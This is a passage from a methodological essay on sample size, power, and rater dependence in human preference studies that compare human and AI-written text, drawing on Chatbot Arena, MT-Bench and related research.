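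When a study compares two configurations of one model through a human writer, the indirect evidence will tend to understate the preference between them. Adding that evidence may still be worthwhile in a small study. With 40 direct judgements alone, the standard error is 7.9 points. Combining direct and indirect evidence cuts it to 5.3 points, and a discrepancy as large as the one for Llama 3 would add a bias of about 2.4 points. The typical total error would then be about 5.8 points, still well below 7.9. A true circle of preferences, like the one in the invented study, would be much more harmful.

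### The consistency check has little power

Researchers can test the assumption by comparing the direct estimate with the indirect one. *A Primer on Network Meta-Analysis for Dental Research* gives the usual test, which divides the difference between the two estimates by its standard error. The variance of that difference is the sum of the variances for all three author pairs, so the pair with the smallest count contributes the most to it.

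In the invented study, the direct and indirect log-odds differ by 1.22 (standard error 0.44, p ≈ 0.005). The test detects this circle, but it would reliably detect only large discrepancies. If the chain implied a 50% win rate for the two models, the true direct win rate would have to be about 77% for the test to have 80% power. For a direct win rate of 60%, power would be about 16%. For a discrepancy like Llama 3's, it would be about 7%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. Detecting a direct win rate of 60% against an implied 50% with 80% power would take roughly 570 judgements on each of the three author pairs.

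Medical researchers have the same problem even with far more data. Veroniki, Mavridis and colleagues simulated three-way comparisons modelled on 303 published ones (*Characteristics of a loop of evidence that affect detection and estimation*, 2014). In a typical case with eight trials and about 2,000 participants, the standard test had 14% power to detect a 35% difference between the direct and indirect odds ratios.

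Unequal counts reduced power further. With 12 trials divided equally among the three comparisons, power to detect a larger discrepancy ranged from 23% to 79%, depending on the size of the trials. With the same 12 trials divided 1, 4 and 7, it ranged from 16% to 49%. Medical trials differ from one another in ways that judgements within one study may not, so the exact figures do not apply to preference studies.

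A non-significant check is therefore very weak evidence that the Bradley–Terry model fits. A small study should report each direct win rate and its count beside the model's estimate, so readers can see where the two disagree and how much of the estimate comes from indirect evidence.

### Missing links and clean sweeps

Two authors can be compared indirectly only if a chain of judgements connects them. If a study compares the human writer only with model A, and model B only with model C, it contains no information about how the human writer compares with model B. The likelihood of the study's results is the same whether models B and C are both excellent or both terrible.

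Software may produce a ranking even when the comparisons don't connect all the models. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 votes among seven models with known strengths and fitted them with Arena's code. When every model was compared with every other, the ranking was correct. When they restricted the pairings so that the comparisons no longer connected all seven models, the code still ranked them all but put four in the wrong places.

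A chain of comparisons can also mislead if its links were judged under different conditions. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, four models performed differently on two kinds of task, and the mix of tasks shifted halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final ranking, because that model's record reflected mostly the first kind of task. A small study runs the same risk if it drops a model midway and then switches to harder prompts, or if specialists judge one link of the chain and general readers judge the other.

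Even when comparisons connect all the authors, the estimates may be unusable. If one author wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as that author's strength increases, so no finite estimate exists. An author who loses every comparison has an estimated strength of zero. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite, unique estimates exist only if, however the authors are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. This condition often fails when counts are small. An author with a true win rate of 90% has a 35% chance of winning 10 judgements out of 10.

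Fang and colleagues describe two closely related remedies. A penalised estimate, such as ridge regression, applies a penalty that grows as the estimated strengths move apart. A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior distribution that makes extreme strengths unlikely. For a single author pair, a simple version adds a few imaginary judgements. After 10 wins out of 10, adding one win and one loss gives an estimate of 11/12, or 92%, while adding half a win and half a loss gives 95%. Both are more sensible than 100%, but they differ only because of the choice of prior. The exact 95% interval from the data alone runs from 69% to 100%, so it includes both estimates. Researchers should state the prior or penalty and show how much the result changes under another reasonable choice.

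These methods cannot repair a disconnected design. If no judgements link two groups of authors, a ridge penalty will still produce strengths for both, but only by giving the groups the same average log strength. Any comparison across the groups then depends on that assumption.

### Uneven sampling on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards also have many model pairs with few or no votes. The Arena data that Bakshi and colleagues used cover 129 models, or 8,256 possible pairs. Only 2,650 of these, about a third, had at least 50 decisive votes.

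Some of this unevenness comes from how often the platform shows each model. Besides the 34% peak for OpenAI and Google, Singh and colleagues report maximum daily sampling rates of 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for the startup Reka in early 2025. These peaks come from a sample of about 5,800 votes, so a single day's rate is noisy and the maximum over many days will overstate a company's usual rate. Shares of all Arena data are also uneven. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

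Removing models also makes vote counts more unequal. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped collecting votes on 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Unequal counts in a dataset also affect later studies that reuse it. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) drew about 25,000 comparisons from Arena and tried to cover 55 models evenly, but it could not include every model equally often because the available pairs were unevenly distributed.

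If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the prompts are comparable, a low sampling rate makes a model's score less precise but does not bias it. This matters because the scores of leading models are close together. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. That 17-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 52%. The intervals extended roughly 20 points on either side of each score and overlapped heavily.

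When a company can test several versions privately and publish only the best score, noise biases that score upward. A significant result from a small study exaggerates the true margin in a similar way.

### Where to put the judgements

A small study can avoid most of these problems by planning its counts. If all three comparisons matter equally, the invented study should split its 240 judgements evenly, with 80 on each author pair. Counting indirect evidence, each pair would then have the equivalent of 120 judgements, up from 88 for the weakest pair under the current split. An uneven split makes sense if the study has one main question. A team that cares mostly about how human writing compares with model writing can reasonably collect fewer judgements between the two models, as long as it says so in advance.

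When the counts are already uneven, new judgements should usually go to the author pair with the fewest. Adding 40 direct judgements between the two models raises the total for that pair from 88 to 128. Adding the same 40 between the human writer and model A raises that total only to about 93. If more direct judgements are impossible, the human writer and model B are the better choice, because they have fewer judgements than the other pair used in the indirect comparison. Forty more judgements there bring the total to 100.

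Adaptive sampling automates this choice. Arena's organisers proposed a rule that picks each author pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the standard error of its win rate. In the invented study, with win rates near 50%, the rule would pick the two models for the next judgement about 64% of the time, the human writer and model B 23%, and the human writer and model A 13%. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena was using this rule.

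Yuan and colleagues tested a method that spreads judgements evenly across model pairs, prompts and individual models while also favouring uncertain pairs. They compared 15 models at a time on their answers to 805 instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. For the same accuracy, their method needed over 17% fewer judgements than random selection, and over 50% fewer when new models joined along the way. Comparing every model with one fixed reference model gave the worst results when the set of models stayed the same. Arena's rule beat random selection with GPT-4o as the judge but not with the weaker GPT-3.5. In a smaller test on human judgements, their method still did best, though the results fluctuated more.

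Such savings matter less with three authors. Random assignment of 240 judgements would typically leave each author pair within about seven of the intended 80, which has almost no effect on statistical power, and a fixed schedule removes that variation. Adaptive methods are more useful when there are many authors or when new ones arrive during the study.

The Bradley–Terry likelihood remains valid under adaptive sampling if each choice of author pair depends only on judgements already recorded, as Bakshi and colleagues point out for Arena. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), who allocated effort across prompts in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, say that Bayesian estimates also remain valid. Ordinary intervals and p-values that assume a count fixed in advance are not guaranteed to remain valid.

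Reweighting can adjust for imbalance after the judgements are collected. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) weights each Arena vote by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability, so that common pairs do not dominate the scores. This is useful if one strength per author is only an approximation, because the fitted strengths then depend on which opponents each author met most often. However, reweighting reduces precision. Giving equal weight to two author pairs with 180 and 20 judgements leaves the equivalent of 72 judgements, as in the table of splits. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the unweighted fit is more precise and reweighting has no benefit. Reweighting also cannot make up for missing data when an author pair has no judgements.

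The worst remedy is to discard judgements until the counts match. Cutting every author pair in the invented study to 40 would throw away half the data. The smallest detectable win rate for the human writer against model A would then rise from 63% to 72%. The comparison between the two models would also become less precise, even though it would keep all its own judgements, because the indirect comparison through the human writer would be worth only 20 judgements instead of 48, reducing the total from 88 to 60. Han and colleagues use a general principle from electrical theory that removing a wire from a network can never lower the resistance between two points. By the same principle, when the statistical model holds, discarding judgements at random can never make an estimate more precise.

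Dropping judgements can be justified if the human writer completed only some of the prompts. Restricting every author pair to those prompts makes the comparisons fairer, but it also limits the conclusions to those prompts.

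## How large preferences are in data already collected

The number of judgements a study needs depends on the margin of preference, which is unknown in advance, so planners use margins from earlier data as a guide. These range from almost zero to near-unanimity. In the public chatbot data of 2023, about 30 judgements would have been enough to detect the preference between a typical pair of models, while the closest pairs would have needed hundreds or thousands.

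### Typical pairs and near ties

Lee measured margins in two collections of human judgements. Both appear to come from the release described in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). One contains 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, with visitors' prompts and answers from 20 models. The other contains about 3,300 judgements from MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions. The MT-Bench raters, mostly graduate students with expertise in the topics, compared answers from six models ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Lee kept the 34 Arena model pairs with at least 200 decisive judgements and all 15 MT-Bench pairs.

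To estimate how often a study of n judgements would detect a preference, Lee drew n judgements at random, with replacement, from those recorded for a pair and tested whether the resulting win rate differed from 50%. Lee repeated this many times and took the share of significant results as the detection probability for that n.

This resampling assumes that the recorded win rate is the true one. Its results therefore match an exact power calculation at that win rate, including any error in it. If readers like two authors equally, 200 judgements will typically give a win rate 2 or 3 points away from 50%. Resampling those judgements with a large enough n would then detect a nonexistent preference almost every time.

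The table gives Lee's margins, in percentage points from 50%, and the judgements each implies for 90% power.

| Position among pairs, closest first | Arena margin | Judgements | MT-Bench margin | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8.2 | 395 | 4.7 | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 19.0 | 73 | 18.7 | 75 |
| Median | 32.1 | 26 | 28.5 | 32 |

Lee also separately examined near ties, which are pairs with a margin of 10 points or less. Six of the 34 Arena pairs were near ties, with a median margin of 7.2 points. Detecting a margin of that size with 90% power takes about 506 judgements. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were near ties, and their median margin of 3.7 points would take about 1,878 judgements to detect with the same power.

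Only six Arena pairs and three MT-Bench pairs are near ties, which is very little evidence. The exact 95% interval for the share of near ties is 7% to 35% for Arena and 4% to 48% for MT-Bench. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the same models appear in several pairs. Lee's interval for the 10th-percentile margin in MT-Bench is 0.7 to 23 points, so the required number of judgements could be from 50 to more than 50,000. Near ties clearly exist, but this evidence is too weak to justify budgeting for 1,878 judgements.

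Machine-translation researchers had already found the same problem. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, examined 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft had collected over two years, with about 1,200 judgements each. Raters scored translations from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between them. For English to French, the comparisons reliably reached significance only when two systems differed by at least 3.8 points, but the median difference was 1.2. The median difference was also too small to detect reliably in eight of the other nine language pairs that Microsoft tested most.

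Lee also found near ties in images and code, though the evidence is weaker. In Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices between generated images, 710 of 5,016 comparisons (14.2%) had a margin of 10 points or less. In BigCodeArena, where people judge programs after running them, 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) did. Lee describes the code data as covering ten models, which can form only 45 pairs, so at least one of these counts must be wrong. The median budgets for the near ties, about 1,600 judgements for images and 1,364 for code, are also roughly a quarter higher than Lee's formula gives for the median margins.

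Lee's inclusion threshold of 10 decisive judgements per comparison is a bigger problem. With exactly 10 judgements, a near tie means 4, 5 or 6 wins. An evenly matched pair would fall outside that range 34% of the time, and a pair with a true win rate of 70% would fall inside it 34% of the time. Each Pick-a-Pic comparison also covers only one prompt, and win rates on single prompts can vary much more than an author pair's overall win rate.

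### Which pairs get the votes

The 34 Arena pairs are not a random sample of model pairs. Lee suggests that comparisons with a clear winner attract more votes, which would make the typical margin look larger than it is. The organisers also affected the sample by at first favouring pairings they expected to be strong, then switching to uniform sampling, and later adding a new model (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023, *Chatbot Arena*).

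Lee checked whether margins changed as votes accumulated. Among pairs that reached 200 judgements, the margin after the first 50 correlated at 0.93 with the final margin. This suggests that margins were stable, but it cannot show how these pairs differed from the rest.

Current data would probably contain more close contests. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the platform may show new and leading models more often than others, and the leading models are now very close. On the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, only 26 rating points separated the first and tenth models. By the usual Elo formula, the first should beat the tenth about 54% of the time, and detecting that preference with 90% power takes about 1,900 judgements. The first and second models were 7 points apart, which implies a 51% win rate and would take about 26,000 judgements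 to detect. But the top model was 222 points above Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, which implies a 78% win rate that 33 judgements would be enough to detect.

A "typical margin between language models" therefore depends mostly on which models the researchers compare.

### Do curated prompts produce larger margins?

Lee's figures show no clear difference between the margins in Arena, which uses open voting, and those in MT-Bench, a curated benchmark. The MT-Bench margin is smaller at all three positions in the table, but the 95% intervals for the two medians overlap heavily (21.6 to 37.1 points for Arena and 18.1 to 40.3 for MT-Bench). The figures therefore do not support Lee's conclusion that a curated benchmark such as MT-Bench produces larger margins than open voting and so makes preferences easier to detect.

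A second comparison does favour MT-Bench. Lee drew subsamples of 50 judgements and calculated how many standard errors each win rate was from 50%. The median was 3.87 for Arena and 6.56 for MT-Bench. But this comparison seems to use different Arena pairs. MT-Bench supplied 3,000 subsamples, or 200 for each of its 15 pairs. At the same rate, Arena's 29,200 subsamples would come from 146 pairs instead of 34. The MT-Bench result is also hard to explain, because 6.56 standard errors corresponds to a margin of about 34 points, whereas the table gives 28.5.

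Lee attributes MT-Bench's supposed advantage to more consistent prompts, since win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in Arena. However, almost every Arena prompt appears only once for a given pair, so its win rate can only be 0% or 100%. Many MT-Bench questions have several judgements, and an average of several judgements varies less than a single one. The 1.5 ratio could therefore arise even if curating the prompts had no effect.

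Another re-analysis seems to favour MT-Bench. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for a small set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough, while MT-Bench required removing 92 of 3,355. They suggest that MT-Bench's expert raters and carefully designed questions may explain the difference.

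The gap between the top two models is a simpler explanation. In Arena, both were preview versions of GPT-4, while in MT-Bench they were GPT-4 and Claude-v1, made by different companies. Huang, Shen and colleagues also found that models with similar scores swap ranks more easily. Curation may still help, but a fair test would use the same models and the same number of judgements per prompt under both methods.

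### Moving judgements between prompts

Readers may favour the human writer strongly in scenes of dialogue and hardly at all in descriptions. A study could find the prompts on which two authors differ most and concentrate its judgements there. Lee proves a theorem about when this can work.

Lee measures the evidence in each judgement by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data distinguish one probability from another. For a prompt type with margin δ, each judgement contributes roughly 2δ² of evidence against an even split. If the margin is the same for every type, each judgement provides the same amount of evidence whatever its type, so changing how judgements are divided among types cannot make up for having too few.

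If the margins differ between types of prompt but researchers don't know how, neglecting any type is risky, because the whole preference might come from it. The safest plan gives each type a share of the judgements equal to its share of the prompts. Lee proves that no other plan does substantially better in the worst case.

When a few prompt types contain most of the signal, a two-stage plan can do better. Researchers first collect a few judgements on every type, then collect the rest on the types with the largest observed margins. In Lee's simulations, this increased power when the signal was concentrated but reduced it when the signal was spread evenly, because the first stage used up judgements. With real Arena votes, the two-stage plan did not increase power on average. For MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, so a study would have missed the preference more than 90% of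 the time under either plan.

For a small study, I would not recommend the two-stage plan even when the signal is concentrated.

 

The plan changes what is being measured, because a win rate on prompts chosen for their large margins does not estimate the win rate on all prompts. Lee's theorem also uses squared margins, so opposite preferences add up instead of cancelling. If readers prefer the human writer 65% of the time on half the prompts and 35% on the other half, the signal is strong under the theorem, but the overall win rate is 50% and an ordinary test of it would have no preference to detect. Moving judgements between author pairs is a separate decision and could still help.

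### When 50 judgements are enough

In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) concluded that 50 articles are enough to establish which of two models people prefer, which is much more optimistic than Lee's conclusion. They hired seven professional proofreaders to rank news summaries by GPT-4, FlanT5-XXL and StableLM, using 100 articles from each of three collections. They then drew 1,000 smaller samples of 25 and 50 articles and checked whether the same model still came out ahead.

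The two studies agree once effect size is taken into account, because Shaib and colleagues mostly compared models of very different quality, whereas Lee's warnings concern the closest pairs. Across three models and three collections, Shaib and colleagues' nine overall win rates ranged from 54% to 90%, and five were 79%. Detecting a 79% win rate with 90% power takes about 31 judgements, almost the same as for the median pairs in Lee's data.

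They also used an easier criterion. Exact calculations for 50 independent judgements show that a model can come out ahead without a statistically significant lead.

| True win rate | Chance that the preferred author is ahead | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 72% | 8% |
| 60% | 90% | 24% |
| 70% | over 99% | 78% |
| 79% | over 99% | 99% |

The results for the one very close contest also cast doubt on the resampling. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, StableLM beat FlanT5 54% of the time. If each article counts as one independent judgement, FlanT5 should have come out ahead in about a quarter of the samples of 50, but Shaib and colleagues report no reversals. The average win rates across their samples also differ from the full-sample rates for this collection, although random resampling should reproduce them closely. The claim that 50 articles are enough is therefore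 convincing for the 79% contests but not for this one.

The question raters were asked could change a margin far more than sampling error could. StableLM beat GPT-4 21% of the time when the proofreaders ranked summaries by overall preference, but 76% of the time when they judged which summary best captured the main details. A margin from an earlier study is therefore a poor guide to the margin in a new study that asks a different question.

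### Choosing a margin to plan for

The small pilot that Lee recommends is too noisy to set the margin. Suppose the true win rate is 55%, and the main study therefore needs 1,051 judgements for 90% power. About 43% of pilots with 50 judgements would lead the team to plan for 411 judgements or fewer, which would give at most 53% power. Another 26% would show a margin of 2 points or less, which would require at least 6,575 judgements. Only 31% would lead to a plan within a factor of two of 1,051.

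*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. In a pilot with 100 patients in each group, 94% of treated patients survive, compared with 90% of controls. The standard error is as large as the 4-point difference. If the true difference is 1 point, the main study needs 16 times as many patients as it would if the pilot's 4-point estimate were correct.

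A pilot can still show whether raters understand the question, finish the task or report many ties. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) also recommends using pilots to test feasibility, and basing the planned effect on cost, benefit or practical relevance. It adds that a pilot large enough to estimate the effect well would make the main study redundant.

It is safer to plan around the smallest margin that would change a decision or a conclusion. If a magazine would keep paying for human stories only if readers preferred them at least 60% of the time, the planning margin is 10 points above an even split, and one author pair needs 263 judgements for 90% power. If 55% would be enough, the pair needs 1,051. Choosing this margin involves a value judgement, and researchers should explain their choice before they collect data.

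Conventional labels for effect size are a poor substitute for existing data. Jacob Cohen's widely used scale, converted to win rates, makes 60% a "small" effect and 74% a "medium" one. Even the "small" effect is far larger than the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena, where the first is expected to win 54% of the time. Gelman and colleagues warn that such labels can be wildly optimistic when researchers study incremental improvements.

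Researchers can use earlier data to check whether a margin is realistic. The models' win rate was 55.3% in Haverals and Martin's blind comparison and about 62% in Zhou and colleagues'. Taking these rates at face value, a study would need about 940 judgements to detect the first preference with 90% power and about 180 to detect the second. The two studies used different kinds of text and asked different questions, so these figures give a rough range rather than a forecast.

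Gelman and colleagues also suggest a way to correct optimistic estimates of an effect. Researchers start with the effect they expect when everything works as intended, halve it because the effect will vary between people, and then allow for people who show no effect. If half the people show none, the average effect is a quarter of the starting figure. A team that expects attentive readers to prefer the human writer 70% of the time would then plan for 55%, and would need 1,051 judgements instead of 66. The method's default proportions are based on medical and social interventions, so a preference study would need its own estimate of how many readers are indifferent.

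The invented study's 240 judgements cannot reliably detect a 5-point margin, however the team divides them. For a 10-point margin, using all 240 to compare the human writer with model A would give about 87% power. Splitting them evenly among three author pairs would give each pair about 37% power from its direct judgements. The team could reasonably drop model B or present the three-way comparison as exploratory.

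Planning for a small margin can waste judgements if the true preference is large. Wei and colleagues tested a remedy in which researchers decide in advance to analyse the data at three points and stop early if the result is already clear. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, each analysis counts a result as significant only if the p-value is below 0.0221. Their preferred version also stops when the p-value is above 0.5, because a significant result then looks unlikely.

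In simulations based on the Microsoft data, this version needed 990 judgements to match the average power of a fixed 1,200-judgement study, a reduction of 18%. The reduction came partly from abandoning close contests, so a team that cares about small margins should leave out the rule for stopping when the p-value is high. Wei and colleagues set the number of analyses before collecting any data, unlike researchers who add judgements until a result becomes significant.

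## What happens when judgements are not independent

The sample sizes given so far assume independent judgements. But in most preference studies, each person judges several text pairs and several people judge each text pair. An analysis that ignores this gives intervals that are too narrow and can find preferences that do not exist.

Dependence between judgements has five common sources. Choosing one text means rejecting the other, so the outcome for one determines the outcome for the other. Raters who read the same pair react to the same strengths and flaws. Each rater applies the same taste to every pair. A text may appear in several pairs, so an unusually good story helps its author each time. Finally, a rater who answers two questions about a pair, such as which text is better written and which is more original, will often give the same answer to both.

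### One choice, two rows

Regression software often works with one row per text. A judgement between the human writer and model A then becomes two rows, coded 1 for the text the rater chose and 0 for the other. A logistic regression on these rows compares the two authors' odds of being chosen. The 120 judgements on this author pair look like 240 observations, but the second row of each judgement adds no information because it is always the opposite of the first.

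Suppose the human writer wins a share p of n judgements. The human writer's odds are p/(1 − p) and the model's are the inverse, so the odds ratio is the square of the human writer's odds. Its logarithm is

log odds ratio = 2 × log(p/(1 − p))

An analysis that treats the rows as independent calculates the variance by adding the reciprocals of four counts, namely each author's wins and losses:

1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) + 1/(n(1 − p)) + 1/(np) = 2/(np(1 − p))

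There are only n judgements, and the log odds estimated from them have a variance of 1/(np(1 − p)). Doubling a quantity quadruples its variance, so the correct variance is 4/(np(1 − p)). The regression's variance is half that, so its standard error is too small by a factor of √2, or about 1.41.

The formula for paired scores, 2σ²(1 − r), gives the same answer. Each choice gives one text a win and the other a loss, so r is −1 and the variance is 4σ², twice the 2σ² for independent rows.

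A result that is 1.96 standard errors from no preference in the two-row regression should be only 1.39 standard errors away. When no preference exists, chance produces a result at least that large about 17% of the time instead of 5%. For example, if raters prefer the human text in 68 of 120 judgements, the regression gives a p-value of about 0.04, while the exact binomial test gives about 0.17. A larger study does not fix this, because the regression understates the standard error by a factor of √2 at every sample size.

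The simplest fix is to enter one row per judgement, recording whether the human writer won, and test whether the win rate differs from 50%. Analysts who need the two-row format can use a cluster-robust standard error, which allows rows in the same cluster to be correlated. The cluster can be the judgement, the rater or the text pair, because each keeps both rows together. Clustering by individual text separates the two rows, so it does not correct the error.

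Adding a random intercept for each judgement does not work either. A random intercept can only account for similarity between rows in a group, but the two rows of a judgement are opposites, one chosen and one rejected. The software therefore estimates the intercept's variance as zero and returns the same standard error as before, which is too small. A random intercept for each rater fails similarly, because every rater's rows contain as many chosen texts as rejected ones, so all raters average 50% however much their tastes differ. Using one row per judgement avoids both problems.

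### What ten judgements from one rater are worth

The more raters differ from one another, the less each rater's later judgements add. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from differences between raters. It is 0 if every rater has the same underlying win rate and 1 if no rater ever switches between authors. At ρ = 0.1, with an average win rate near 50%, raters' underlying win rates have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so a rater who chooses the human writer two times in three would not be unusual.

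If each rater makes m judgements, dependence multiplies the variance of the overall win rate by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose all 240 judgements in the invented study compared the human writer with model A. With 10 judgements per rater and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 240 judgements provide as much information as 240/1.9, or about 126, independent ones. Power to detect a 60% win rate falls from about 87% to about 61%. An analyst who ignored the dependence would get false positives about 16% of the time, and one who also entered each judgement as two independent rows would get them about 31% of the time.

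The table shows the effective number of judgements for other ways of collecting 240.

| Raters × judgements each | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 × 1 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 48 × 5 | 222 | 200 | 171 | 133 |
| 24 × 10 | 203 | 166 | 126 | 86 |
| 12 × 20 | 174 | 123 | 83 | 50 |
| 3 × 80 | 93 | 48 | 27 | 14 |

Even a small ρ can greatly reduce the effective number of judgements when each rater makes many. One rater's judgements never provide more information than 1/ρ independent ones, or 10 at ρ = 0.1. Asking the 24 raters for 20 judgements each instead of 10 would raise the effective number from 126 to only 166. Recruiting another 24 raters to make 10 judgements each would add just as many judgements but raise the effective number to 253.

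Unequal contributions make matters worse. When rater i makes mᵢ judgements, the design effect becomes

1 + (Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ − 1)ρ

Suppose six raters make 25 judgements each and the other 18 make five each. The total is still 240 and the average is still 10, but Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ is 17.5. The design effect rises to 2.65 and the effective number of judgements falls to 91. Giving less weight to each judgement from the six recovers some of the loss, and the best weights raise the effective number to 108.

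Dependence can also narrow the gap in information between author pairs with different numbers of judgements. In the invented study as designed, each rater makes five judgements on the human writer and model A but only one or two on the two models. At ρ = 0.1, the 120 judgements on the first pair carry as much information as 86 independent ones, and the 40 on the second pair carry as much as 37. The first pair therefore has about 2.3 times as much information as the second, rather than three times as much. The smallest win rate that the study can reliably detect rises from 63% to 65% for the first pair and from 72% to 73% for the second.

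### Few raters, many false positives

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated what happens when analysts ignore these differences between raters. In each of their experiments, 60 raters judged summaries of 100 news articles, with five articles per rater. They used the ratings to estimate how much raters and articles vary, then generated artificial studies in which every summarisation system was equally good. Each artificial study had 100 articles and three judgements per summary, and only the total number of raters changed.

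When three annotators judged everything, ordinary tests falsely found a significant difference in about 40% of the studies. With 60 annotators, the false-positive rate was about 8%, rather than the intended 5%. The design effect gives similar rates even when annotators differ only modestly in taste. If ρ is 0.05, the rate is about 42% when each annotator judges 100 articles and 7% when each judges five.

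In Steen and Markert's study, annotators often disagreed about individual summaries, but the systems' average scores were still reliable. Agreement on individual summaries was only 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When Steen and Markert split the data into halves that shared no annotators or articles, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.91 or higher. Individual quirks average out over dozens of annotators, but three annotators are too few for that.

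They also compared having several annotators judge the same articles with giving each annotator different ones, keeping the total number of judgements the same. Using different articles always gave more power, especially when there were few judgements. A second judgement of the same summary mostly adds information about that summary, while a judgement on a new article also adds information about the system. The extreme version of this design would give each annotator only one article, but the cost of recruiting and instructing so many people makes that unrealistic.

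The same reasoning settles a question about the invented study, whose 120 judgements on the human writer and model A could come from 120 text pairs or from 12. With R raters, T text pairs and n judgements, spread evenly, the variance of the win rate near 50% is about

¼ × (ρ_R/R + ρ_T/T + (1 − ρ_R − ρ_T)/n)

where ρ_R and ρ_T are the intraclass correlations for raters and text pairs. If both are 0.1, the judgements are worth 86 independent ones with 120 text pairs but only 52 with 12. The correlation for text pairs may be smaller than that. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), where people chose between stories by different models, it was 0.030 for overall preference. At that value, the design with 12 text pairs is worth 72 judgements, still clearly fewer than 86.

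Differences between raters also explain why Card and colleagues found that three raters and 100 items are usually too few. Their simulated raters differed in how generous they were and in how much they favoured one system over another. They point out that a simulation with identical raters might overestimate power. In a pairwise choice, a rater's generosity cancels out because it applies to both texts, but a preference for one author does not. Their power figures for rating studies therefore do not apply directly to pairwise studies, which still need more raters.

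In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled existing labels to simulate a comparison between a model that answered as people do and a worse one, made by changing 30% of the answers at random. One dataset contained social media comments that people had labelled for toxicity in batches of 20. When the researchers ignored which rater had labelled which comments, 500 annotations were enough to tell the models apart by accuracy. When they kept each batch and its raters together, they needed 2,500. The number of annotations needed also rose fivefold for three other performance measures and doubled for three more.

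The "fivefold" figure is rough. Pandita and colleagues tried only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from two to ten times. Keeping batches together also preserves differences between batches of comments, so raters may not account for the whole increase. The increase can also be larger than fivefold. In another dataset, where all 123 raters had labelled the same 350 conversations, the budget for one measure rose from 5,000 to 50,000 when only 20% of the answers were changed.

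Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item. Their advice differs from Steen and Markert's because the two teams wanted to measure different things. Pandita's team tested how well models reproduce people's labels for each item, and several of their measures depend on how people's opinions on that item are distributed. A study of an author's overall win rate does not need a precise win rate for every text pair. Even in the toxicity data, the result for accuracy was strongest with one annotation per comment. Both papers support hiring more people in total. An earlier power analysis, *How Many Raters Do You Need?*, also supports this, having found that telling similar models apart takes more annotators than researchers typically use.

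*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) used three annotators to compare 28 pairs of systems. A test that treated items as the only source of chance variation found significant differences in 19 pairs, while a test that treated annotators as a sample from a wider population found none. A test based on three people has almost no power, but all three annotators agreed on the direction of the difference in only five pairs, fewer than the seven or so expected if each had chosen at random.

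### Why Lee found almost no inflation

Lee concluded that dependence between judgements was negligible in Chatbot Arena. For each model pair, Lee compared the ordinary standard error with one that allows judgements on the same prompt to be correlated. The median ratio was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001. This appears to conflict with a fivefold increase in the required budget.

But over 99.9% of Arena's prompts occurred only once for a given model pair. When a cluster contains a single judgement, the design effect is 1 whatever the value of ρ, so this check could not have found any meaningful inflation. Lee did not cluster by rater, so the result does not show whether repeat voters kept favouring the same model.

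The Arena result also does not apply to MT-Bench, which has almost three judgements per question for each model pair, enough for dependence to matter. The result does illustrate an advantage of using each prompt once, because the ordinary standard error already includes the variation between prompts.

A separate calculation by Lee is too pessimistic for most studies because it treats all judgements as one cluster, as if a single rater had made every one. At ρ = 0.001, one cluster never provides more information than 1,000 independent judgements, so no number of judgements would be equivalent to the 1,051 needed to detect a 55% win rate with 90% power. The design effect depends on cluster size as well as ρ. With 10 judgements per rater and the same ρ, it is only 1.009, and the requirement rises to about 1,060.

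### 86,000 readers and five text pairs

Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published a quiz in *The New York Times* on 9 March 2026, according to Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*. Readers chose between short passages by famous writers and versions by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given each human passage and told to write a version in its own voice. More than 86,000 people took the quiz, SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports, but it had only five text pairs. The essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* gives the results for each pair.

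| Human passage | Readers who preferred the AI passage |
|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
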